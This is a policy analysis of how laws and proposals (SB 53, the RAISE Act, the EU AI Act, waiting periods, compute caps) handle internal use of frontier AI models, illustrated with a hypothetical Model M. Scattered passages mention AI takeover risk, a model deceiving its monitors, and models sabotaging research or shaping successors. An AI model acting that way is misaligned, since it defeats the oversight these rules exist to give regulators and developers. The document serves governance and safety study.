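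The model's permissions, such as permission to change the company's code, may be a better guide to when internal use begins, because computer systems can record when someone grants them. A rule could count the earliest of several such permissions as first use, with total use as a backstop. It would miss a researcher who copies the model's suggestions by hand, but it would catch the uses in which the model acts with the least supervision.

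Developers can also set a checkpoint before internal use when they choose to. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test Claude Mythos Preview for misalignment before wide internal use, according to Charnock and colleagues. Delaney and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that an early version was available inside the company from 24 February 2026. The company's August risk report also describes a review process before internal deployment. A law could require every developer to have such a checkpoint and to record when each model passes it. Developers would still choose where to put the checkpoint, so the law would have to limit what a model may do before reaching it.

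Gradual improvement creates a similar problem after the first report. Suppose a developer must report any gain of more than 10 per cent on some measure of ability, and each update brings a gain of 3 per cent. If the developer compares each version only with the one before, it never has to report, even though ten updates produce a total gain of 34 per cent. If it compares each version with the last one it reported, it must report the fourth update, when the total gain reaches 12.6 per cent. Delaney and colleagues use the second comparison, asking what has changed since the previous report.

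Charnock and colleagues set a 90-day limit for reporting on internal use, as they do for benchmark results, but would require a report sooner if the company significantly changed how it uses its internal models. New kinds of sensitive work would also need reporting, even if the developer thinks its safety case already covers them. This approach suits gradual change better than a single checkpoint, but Charnock and colleagues leave defining "significant change" to future work.

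### Haste and leaks

Charnock and colleagues share some of Greenblatt's worry about rushed work. They think significant changes may come often, giving companies a reason to hurry their reports or prepare them improperly. Anthropic's 24-hour window suggests how little time a company may allow when staff are waiting for a model. A day is enough to run automated tests, but not to study whether the model would help people build a weapon.

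Delaney and colleagues reduce the pressure by matching the size of a report to the size of the change. A developer may reuse expensive studies if they are recent and still valid, and does not have to supply every item on the paper's list. The 14-day limit also lets staff start using the model while colleagues finish the report, but a dangerous model may then be in use for two weeks before any outsider can object. A rule could instead require the developer to send a short notice with its main test results before use begins, and the full argument two weeks later.

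More time does not solve the problem of leaks. From a leaked report on an unreleased model, competitors can learn that a launch is coming, and thieves can learn that there is something worth stealing. METR accepts that secrecy gives a model some protection. It compares early reports to the handling of newly found software flaws, which can be disclosed responsibly without telling everyone at once. Charnock and colleagues suggest first telling auditors and regulators how a new model relates to older ones, then publishing the information after a short delay.

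A public report can also describe a model's risk without naming the model. One of the two main models in Anthropic's August assessment of misalignment appears only as "Model 2". But competitors would still learn from a sudden rise in the risk that the company had made progress.

### Why companies might resist, or agree

An early trigger affects the advantage a company gets from keeping its best model to itself. Kwon and Casper expect companies to arrange their activities to keep such advantages, whatever rules apply. They also point out that good security takes time and money, while competition rewards the company that starts using a model first.

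A rule that covers every company removes part of this problem, since no developer falls behind by obeying it. Kwon and Casper argue that the rule need not require new practices, because developers already test and secure comparable models before offering them to customers and could do the same before internal use.

Amodei's support shows that opposition is not universal. According to the essay, Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and those companies often then take an interest in the same practices. Amodei has an obvious stake in this account, but METR has also reported on the risks of internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, after each gave it access to its most capable internal models. That access is more than a written disclosure would require, but it is voluntary, and a company can withdraw it when it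 becomes inconvenient.

A law would need penalties, and Kwon and Casper list fines scaled to revenue and personal liability for executives who knowingly mislead. They also mention barring a company from releasing models until it shows that its internal use complies. Such a ban would hurt a company that sells its models, but hardly one that intends to keep its best model to itself. A regulator also has to learn of a violation before it can punish it. They consider whistleblower protection essential because employees may be the only reliable source of that information.

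### Telling a regulator or telling the public

A confidential notice can arrive early and contain details that would be dangerous to publish. Delaney and colleagues would put information about insider threats in a separate confidential annex, because a list of access controls could also help someone get round them. They also suggest taking into account that a misbehaving AI system might read whatever is published.

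Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* takes a similar approach to security. Developers would describe their security programme publicly in general terms and share the details with a designated agency on request. Relying on requests is a weakness when the agency does not know that an internal model exists, because, as Kwon and Casper observe, a regulator can ask for documents only if it knows what to ask for and from whom. The first notice therefore has to be automatic, even if the details follow on request.

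Also, if a report is confidential, few people can tell whether it is true. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer could understate a model's risks if nobody outside the company has access to it. A public summary gives employees, researchers and rival companies a chance to notice a false claim, and leaves a record that people can later cite against the company. The summary also lets people prepare, as in METR's example of the image generator.

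The worry about hidden power makes it even more important who is told about a model. If only the company and one government agency know about it, the company can no longer surprise that agency. But everyone else, including legislators and courts, still doesn't know, and the officials who do might want the model for themselves. Stix and colleagues would limit public information to calm the race between companies, but this would leave citizens dependent on the few officials who receive the reports.

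A rule could set different deadlines for informing the regulator and the public. For Model M, the regulator might receive a notice by 12 January and the public a summary 60 days later, on 13 March. A general description that was two months old would give competitors little help, and the public would still hear about the model 38 days before its release. Postponing the release should not extend the 60 days. Otherwise, a company could keep a model secret indefinitely by never releasing it.

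## The case for limiting internal use as well as reporting it

A regulator who learns of the hypothetical Model M on its first day of internal use still has to study the report, question the company and decide how to respond. Meanwhile, the company can use the model to build its successor. Several authors conclude that even a prompt report leaves the regulator too little time to act unless the company also has to slow down.

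A regulator who needs five months to decide would already be too late for Model M. If progress became twice as fast, the developer could have its next large improvement ready in 60 days instead of 120, but the regulator would still need five months.

A change of that size may already have happened once. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's November 2026 estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration.

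Concern about this feedback predates the estimate. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) cites a call by scientists from several countries for a red line against AI systems improving themselves without explicit human approval. The think tank IFP reports that in July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes pacing, which means choosing how fast development goes, from a pause, which halts progress and resumes it later. Leicht complains that nobody has agreed how to pace development.

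### How a waiting period works

Amodei proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of AI models. Anthropic and its competitors have done this for years in minor ways, such as having a model write code that filters training data. In the extreme case, a model would build its successor, which would build its own successor, with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI may soon be able to do this and that no company should allow it.

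Amodei proposes a waiting period after training during which a new model may not be used to help improve future models' capabilities. In the passage that Lifland quotes, the law would set this period at "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

Anthropic has not adopted that period itself. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei said that Anthropic may lengthen the period and that even a short one prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. Because the experiment is voluntary, Anthropic can also shorten or end it.

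Any such rule has to specify when the clock starts. Anthropic counts from the end of training, but training has no clear end when developers keep refining a model between tests. The forum post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a more exact starting point. The developer would regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and send an auditor a hash of each one, which is a short fingerprint of its exact weights. The clock for each checkpoint would start when the auditor receives its hash. Changing the weights changes the hash, so a developer could not wait with one version and then use a better one.

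The rule also has to specify which models must wait. Amodei's legal period would cover those with "significantly greater capabilities", but this doesn't specify what they are compared with. In annawang's design, a whole family of models must wait as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait. This stops a developer from avoiding the wait by making many small improvements. Models below a minimum level of capability would be exempt, and a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would be penalized.

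The two proposals differ most in what they forbid. Amodei would only forbid using Model M to work on the capabilities of future models. During the wait, staff could still use it to look for security holes, study its alignment or even draft contracts. annawang would allow only safety testing. The narrower ban burdens the company less and lets its safety and security teams use a better model before the capabilities researchers can. The wider ban is easier to check and also reduces the number of people who could misuse the model.

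With the narrower ban, someone has to decide what counts as capabilities research. Anthropic's wording covers research "aimed at" improving capabilities, but a method that makes a model follow instructions more safely may also make it more useful for research. If the ban depends on what researchers intend, a company can classify much of this work as safety research without lying.

Neither version stops the developer from continuing to train the new model. annawang considered blocking that too, but thought developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Better algorithms would also accumulate during the wait, and the developer could apply them all at once when it ended.

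The rule also needs some flexibility. In an emergency, annawang's auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage. A standards body would then confirm or revoke the decision. The ordinary period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because more capable models can have problems that short tests miss, such as ones that emerge over long tasks or when many copies work together.

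### Time to inspect and delay to progress

Suppose Model M finishes training on 12 January. Its developer could start using it to work on its successors on 26 January under Anthropic's experiment, on 13 March under a 60-day rule, or on 12 April under a 90-day rule, eight days before its public release. A regulator who hears about the model when training ends and needs 30 days to act would finish on 11 February. That is well before the work could begin under either rule, but 16 days after it could begin under Anthropic's experiment.

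All 60 days count as time for inspection. They do not all count as delay to AI progress, because researchers carry on with the previous model. Let W be the length of the wait, and let r be how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. In W days the old model allows only as much progress as the new one would have allowed in W/r days. The loss is the difference:

delay to the next model = W × (1 − 1/r)

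If Model M makes research 1.5 times as fast, the wait delays its successor by a third of the wait's length. That is 20 days for a 60-day wait, 30 days for a 90-day wait and about five days for a 14-day wait. If Model M speeds up research by only 10 per cent, a 60-day wait delays its successor by less than six days.

The delays add up when every new model has to wait, and a wait of fixed length slows research more when progress is faster. When a new generation arrives every 120 days, a 60-day wait holds research half a generation behind. If generations begin to arrive every 30 days, the same wait holds it two generations behind, and with the same 1.5-fold gain each time, research goes 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times slower than it could. This larger slowdown fits Amodei's description of the waiting period as "a control rod" that keeps the automation loop from accelerating out of control, quoted in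 *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

A delay can give a company much more time for inspection than it loses in progress. In its other recent delay, Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said this helped the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Lifland's modelling suggests that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continued. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

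### What the simulations show

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to simulate the automation of AI research and of nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock used the project's latest model to estimate the effect on a later milestone, superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

| Source | Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|---|
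| Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60 to 90 days) |
| Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days) |
| Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

The two sets of figures are closer than they look. The lower end of Lifland's range for white-collar work, about three and a half months, presumably comes from a 60-day wait, which would delay superintelligence by about four months. Later milestones are delayed more because more new models have had to wait by then, and each wait matters more if progress has sped up. Gould and Bostock explain the modest effect by the same reasoning that underlies the formula above, which is that research continues with the best model already in use, and that model is only slightly behind.

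Lifland's results for the longer wait rest on assumptions that Lifland calls generous: the rule takes effect in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. A law that passed later, or covered only models with significantly greater capabilities, would achieve less. The 14-day figures also assume that the wait stays in place throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. Gould and Bostock give exact day counts, but that precision does not make them more certain.

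*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a variant of the model in which the forecast depends heavily on an uncertain quantity, the rate at which AI gets better at judging whether a gain on a test means that a model is really better. The variant separates this kind of research judgement from knowing which small experiments will work at full scale, which is easier to measure and so easier to train. It predicts automation of nearly all white-collar work by June 2027 if AI improves at the harder kind as quickly as the original model assumes, and by February 2029 if it improves at a sixth of that rate. That 20-month difference is far larger than any delay in the table.

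Even so, a few months could matter if events move quickly. According to ronbodkin, the AI Futures Project's median forecast for the same milestone is July 2027, about six months after Lifland's rule would begin. If Lifland's simulation is based on the same forecast, a delay of three and a half to five months would extend the remaining time by more than half.

### Whether the extra time makes anyone safer

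A delay helps only if people use it to reduce the danger. In September 2026, Amodei argued that capabilities should advance more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up, and that the industry must use the time it gained wisely.

The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, analyses how slower research affects the risk. Safety researchers have longer to learn before each new capability arrives, but the world also spends longer at each level of capability. If the monthly risk at some level is h and the level lasts four months, the total risk there is roughly 4h. If a delay stretches this to five months, the monthly risk must fall by at least a fifth to keep the total from rising.

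Gan also compares taking computing power for safety research from capabilities research with taking it from services for customers. In one case, Gan assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts this to 51 per cent. The best tested rule that also takes some from capabilities research comes within one percentage point of that result. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes from the extra safety work rather than from slower progress.

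This is a problem for a waiting period that forbids one kind of research without requiring another. But the 75 per cent figure is an assumption, and Gan's regulator can delay any capability only for a limited time, so the result is of little use for judging a slowdown of several years. Gan also finds that it matters whether safety work itself advances capabilities, a difficulty that a narrow ban also faces.

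### A government power to block internal use

When a waiting period ends, the company may use its model unless someone stops it. Amodei proposes giving the government the power to block unacceptably risky internal training or use. The power would also cover releases, and a well-defined administrative process would guard against "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", in the wording that Lifland quotes.

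A waiting period keeps the model out of capabilities research even if the regulator does nothing, while a power to block lets the company go ahead until the regulator has made a decision and can defend it. The regulator's discretion to lengthen the wait is a middle option, since the regulator could keep a worrying model out of research for longer without having to ban it.

Anthropic's earlier draft bill was narrower. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a threshold of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. According to Neely's *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to block the release, and the risk would have to be imminent. Neely credits Anthropic for proposing a test a court could enforce, but questions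 letting a company draft the standard a court will judge it by.

The court's test would be hard to apply to internal use. A company that uses Model M to build a more dangerous successor might not threaten 50 lives this month, even if the successor would do so next year. "Unacceptable risk" could cover such a case, but it gives a judge much less guidance.

Government sign-off also has opponents. The investor David Sacks has mocked Amodei's ideas as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle departments that many Americans associate with long queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That supports sign-off for releases better than sign-off for internal use, since regulators in most industries approve what a company sells and leave its research tools alone. METR's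 comparison with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology fits internal use better, because governments also control those inside the laboratory.

Amodei writes that states should be free to go further than such a federal law in most areas, and that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability for harm (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A state could then presumably require a longer wait than the federal one.

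### Critics who want a much longer delay

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer inadequate almost beyond words. If it takes six more generations of Claude before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control, and no progress happens during each wait, the waits would delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström considers these assumptions favourable to Anthropic. If research continued during the waits and each generation made it 1.5 times as fast, the delay would be only 28 days.

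Gould and Bostock judge the legal waiting period against Amodei's statement in September that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A 60-day wait gives about four extra months. But the wait is only one part of Amodei's plan, which also includes blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. How much delay blocking would add depends on how often the government used it.

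Some critics want to pause development entirely. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, development would resume as slowly as the US could manage without losing. Lifland believes it will take many years, not one or two, to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence.

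Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and believes that careful developers can make the risks very small. Much of the dispute about the number of days depends on whether he is right about the risks. A few months per model could be enough if a company mostly needs time to test the model, tighten security and fix what it finds, but if nobody yet knows how to make superintelligent AI safe, they won't learn how from a few months of testing.

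*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a longer waiting period, in which companies would use a model for AI research only after perhaps nine months had passed since it finished training. This would slow progress and delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. If new generations keep arriving every 120 days, researchers would be working with a model more than two generations old.

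### Caps on computing power for research

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead let companies use their newest model freely but cap the share of each company's computing power that goes to capabilities research. In their example, that share falls from 64 to 19 per cent, while the share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid self-improvement, by a year. They don't expect this to be enough and would use the year to set up something more durable.

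To enforce the cap, each company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, which model it used and how many hours it took. Staff and AI classifiers would sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This is stricter than Anthropic's test, which is based on the aim of the research. Larsen and Dean admit that capabilities research is hard to define precisely. Dean and Larsen (2026) estimate on the proposal's website that, with extra safeguards, auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat.

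A cap on AI R&D compute takes effect immediately by leaving researchers fewer chips for experiments, whereas a waiting period has no effect until a better model is ready. But a cap would allow a company to use Model M to develop its successor on the day training ended, before anyone had inspected Model M. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) finds caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better overall. It favours using both if politically feasible, or focusing on one if that one proves much easier to pass.

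Limiting internal use and reporting it both depend on knowing what a company's chips are doing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) points out that a company could evade a waiting period by running the forbidden model on chips that no auditor monitors. An auditor who holds the model's hash can recognise it, but only on chips the auditor can inspect.

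A company could also label capabilities research as safety work. Lifland and colleagues would make companies publish the code and outputs of their required safety research, with few exceptions. Publication would make serious cheating easier to notice. It would also remove much of the reward for cheating, because competitors could use the results too.

### The fear of falling behind

A company that waits alone gives its competitors time to catch up. With Model M's 1.5-fold gain, a voluntary 60-day wait would set its developer back about 20 days for each new generation, compared with about five days for a 14-day wait. Häggström criticizes Anthropic for not adopting the longer period without guarantees that OpenAI and others will do the same. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. A law would remove the competitive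 disadvantage of waiting among US companies, but not between the US and China.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the US can slow down without giving up its real advantage over China, which is about nine times as much computing power for AI rather than a research lead of a few months. As AI takes over more of the research, the US can use its chips to run more AI researchers and experiments at once. A waiting period would not reduce the number of chips, so the US could still speed up later if it had to.

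Lifland and colleagues add that slower progress in the US would slow China as well. Chinese companies can train their models on the outputs of American ones, or steal American algorithms and weights, so they would have less to copy. But they could keep copying while American companies wait, so the gap would still shrink. If the American lead is only a few months, a delay of two to five months could use up much of it.

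Parrack considers several ways the argument from computing power could fail. China might pool its chips in a single project while American companies kept theirs separate. Export controls, which limit China's supply of advanced chips, might stop working. Or the US might lose its lead by accident, which would be hard to notice in time if Chinese developers also kept their best models internal.

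## What present laws require while a model is still internal

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and the European Union set no waiting period and no cap on the computing power a company may use for research. While a model is internal, they mostly require its developer to write policies, assessments and reports. How much these documents shorten the disclosure delay depends on when each is due, who reads it and whether the developer must report a capability jump in it.

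### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier developers", defined as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold. The main duties concerning internal use apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

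The revenue test reduces the burden on small companies, but it is a poor fit for internal use. A company with investors' money but no revenue could train the world's strongest model without having to report regularly to California on how it uses the model. It would still have to report serious incidents, though the act's fines apply only to large developers.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a safety policy, called a frontier AI framework. The framework has to describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". This is the closest the act comes to a trigger before internal use, but it works only through the developer's own policy, and the developer does not have to send anyone its review of Model M. The act does not define "extensively", so the developer can also largely decide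 when the review is due. A policy that treated use by 200 researchers as an extended trial rather than extensive use might satisfy the text.

Every three months, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessments it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are the first information the state receives. The developer can instead specify another "reasonable schedule" in writing, and the act does not require the office to agree. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the confidential portal through which the office receives the summaries.

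A summary need not mention a capability jump. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. This list does not include skill at AI research. The developer could therefore send an honest summary that omits the 1.5-fold speedup in research if it concludes that Model M is no more likely to evade control than its predecessor.

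Few people would see the confidential summary. The act expressly allows the office to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision does not mention internal-use summaries. The office's annual report to the legislature, which begins in January 2027, covers only incidents. The act also does not empower the office to halt the use of a model.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it and state whether it was associated with internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

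The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the theft of Model M's weights in February would not by itself create a duty to report. A model's deception of its developer to evade monitoring counts if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The developer does not have to publish its report until release. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Giving a model to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. A company can therefore let METR test Model M in January and publish nothing until it releases the model in April. This removes a possible reason to keep evaluators out, but it also means that outside testing does not make the report due any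 earlier.

Employees might speak up sooner. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public or a violation of the act. A research engineer who notices that Model M finishes a week's work in a day is probably not in that group. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations, but a jump in capability is not a violation.

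### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the amended text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, eleven days before Model M's first internal use.

The final text, from the New York State Senate (2026), repeals the earlier version and follows SB 53 closely. It has the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and the same definition of catastrophic risk, and it also uses the word "extensively" without defining it. Like SB 53, it requires public reports at release and confidential summaries every three months. But several of the differences between the two laws matter while a model is internal.

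A developer needs the state office's agreement to submit its summaries on a different schedule. The office, part of the Department of Financial Services, may pass the summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. New York's officials can therefore share a warning about Model M with someone better placed to act on it.

Incident reports are due within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot postpone the deadline by continuing to investigate after the facts are clear. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

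New York also requires registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years. This duty can apply before training ends and before any report on the model itself is due. But the statement covers only the company's names, offices, major owners and contact people. The office can use it to identify which companies to watch, but not which models they have. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

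The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A company that trained and used Model M entirely in California might have no duties under the act specific to that model until its release. Kwon and Casper point out that the act, unlike SB 53, lacks whistleblower protections.

The most useful difference may be the office's power to adopt regulations to implement the act, although this has no effect yet. The office may also consider additional reporting requirements, and could perhaps require a notice at first internal use without waiting for a new law. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services a much narrower power, to accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting in place of the state's own.

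Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The report groups the three states' laws as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's earliest requirement is a notice triggered by computing power, which may be due before training ends. After that, developers that sign the Code of Practice have duties throughout a model's life, including light tests at points they choose. They must also assess systemic risks, the AI Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable general-purpose models.

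The Code's list of possible sources of systemic risk includes the ability to automate AI research, which California's definition of catastrophic risk does not. A signatory would therefore have to consider the ability that makes Model M important. The Code also allows signatories to keep developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Of all the duties described here, this comes closest to a limit on internal use, but the company sets the standard and judges its own compliance.

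The European authorities receive much less information than the developer has to produce. Kwon and Casper distinguish the Safety and Security Framework, a high-level description of a developer's processes, from the Model Report, which contains detailed evaluation results for a particular model. The developer has to submit the Model Report only when it places the model on the market. It must report serious incidents at any stage, even if it never releases the model.

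The Model Report would be very useful if it came earlier. Pistillo (2026) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that it must describe how the developer has used the model, including to develop other models, and outline how the developer intends to improve it over the next six months, including with other AI. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a report on either subject. For Model M, the report would explain in April how the company had been using the model since January.

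### Whether internal use counts under the AI Act

This timetable assumes that a model reaches the market when customers can use it. Pistillo, who also co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*, calls the Act's coverage of internal use an open question but argues that the Act could cover most such use.

The EU AI Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service in the EU, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". An AI system combines a model with the software, tools and permissions that let it act. A developer that lets its European staff use an internal coding agent therefore seems to be putting an AI system into service.

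It is harder to show that the Act covers internal use of general-purpose models, because its scope clause mentions only placing them on the market. Pistillo relies on Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. Under the recital, a model counts as placed on the market when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service. A model that edits the company's code or launches training runs needs tools and permissions, so it is already part of a system. On this reading, Model M is legally placed on the market on 12 January, although no customer can use it until 20 April.

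Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would be odd, because the Act would then cover weaker, specialised systems inside a company but not the general-purpose models that can do more harm.

The same recital contains a serious objection, which Pistillo quotes in a footnote. Under it, the obligations for models do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that its AI research fits this description. Regulators could answer that Model M is essential to the products the company will sell next, though this answer would be weaker if the company planned to keep Model M's successors internal too. A recital can help interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles, so neither passage settles the question.

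The Act also has two exceptions for research. One covers models and systems that a company builds and uses for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Model M does not qualify, since staff also use it to draft contracts and the company intends to sell it.

A model built only for AI research would be a less clear case. The Act separates scientific research from product-oriented research without defining either, so Pistillo turns to the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under that regulation, scientific research is done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while work to improve a production process is product-oriented. By analogy, deliberately training a model with a flaw to study it would be scientific research, while finding ways to use the company's chips more efficiently would be product-oriented.

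Pistillo concedes that the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is an enormous scientific research project, and a discovery made for its own sake may later become the basis of a commercial model. But under this test, most work to make the next model more capable would not qualify for the exception.

The other exception covers research, testing and development before a system goes into service. If internal use counts as going into service, this exception ends when internal use begins. It would cover the tests a company runs on Model M before 12 January, but not the work Model M does afterwards.

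Kwon and Casper also think that Recital 97 brings most internal models within the Act. Yet they expect regulators to receive mainly the high-level framework for models that stay internal, because the detailed report depends on market placement. These views are hard to reconcile, because if Model M counts as placed on the market under the recital from its first day of internal use, its Model Report would seem to be due that day, 98 days before release. This open question could affect the disclosure delay more than any other in these laws.

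Pistillo argues that the Act may also apply when a company uses a model abroad and shares the results with its staff in Europe. Even so, a developer might avoid the Act until April by keeping both Model M and its output away from its European offices.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced models for dangers such as scheming and loss of control. According to Kwon and Casper, developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, not just a summary. This duty would apply even to models that have not been released.

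The bill's main sanction is to prohibit a developer that fails to comply from deploying its model, but the bill defines deployment as giving access to the model "outside the custody of the developer". Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could use a powerful model internally for years, in breach of its duty to take part, without being affected by the prohibition. Officials would probably find out only if an employee told them or the company eventually released the model.

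### Model M under each law

To compare the laws, assume that Model M's developer is large, has staff in New York and Europe, and has signed the Code of Practice. It settles the size of the training run on 1 October 2026 and first uses the model internally on 12 January 2027, which is Day 0. On 1 February, staff discover that Model M has been deceiving its monitors in a way that counts as a critical safety incident. The developer sends its summaries on the last day of each calendar quarter.

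| Duty | When it applies | Who is told | What they learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notice based on computing power | By 15 October 2026 (day −89) | European Commission | A large model is coming |
| New York registration | By 1 January (day −11) | State office; the public sees a list of developers | Who the developer is |
| California and New York review before "extensive" internal use | When the developer considers use extensive | Nobody outside | Nothing |
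| New York incident report | By 4 February (day 23) | State office | What happened, and whether internal use was involved |
| California incident report | By 16 February (day 35) | Office of Emergency Services | The same |
| California and New York internal-use summaries | 31 March (day 78) | Each state's office, in confidence | The developer's summary of any catastrophic risk assessment |
| EU Model Report | By 20 April (day 98), or by day 0 if internal use counts as market placement | EU AI Office | Detailed test results and how the company has used the model |
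| California and New York public reports | By 20 April (day 98) | Everyone | Summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Proposed federal act | Materials on request; prohibition from 20 April (day 98) | Department of Energy | Potentially everything, if it knows to ask |

If there is no incident and internal use does not count as market placement, the developer can use Model M for 78 days before it has to tell any government. An office that received the summary on 31 March and needed 30 days to act would finish on 30 April (day 108), 12 days before the developer could have a similarly large improvement ready. If progress were twice as fast, that improvement could be ready by day 60, which is 48 days before the office would finish.

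The developer could report the assessment even later than day 78, because neither state law limits the age of the information in a summary. If the developer takes 30 days to prepare each summary, the March one covers assessments finished by 1 March. The developer could leave an assessment finished on 2 March until the next summary, on 30 June, which is day 169 and more than two months after release. A developer that told California it would report every six months could also send its first summary on 30 June, if six months is a "reasonable" interval.

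### The gaps that Kwon and Casper find

Kwon and Casper trace these delays to three gaps: unclear scope, fixed assessments of systems that keep changing, and regulators' lack of information. They think the gaps persist partly because legislators borrowed from product regulation, which assumes a company develops something and then sells it.

The undefined "extensively" and the dispute over "putting into service" are both problems of scope. The Code of Practice creates another by letting companies define their own risk levels and decide which are acceptable. Kwon and Casper worry that a company could classify its internal environment as low-risk and use weaker safeguards there. Clearer definitions would help, but Kwon and Casper warn that a strict line could also burden ordinary research.

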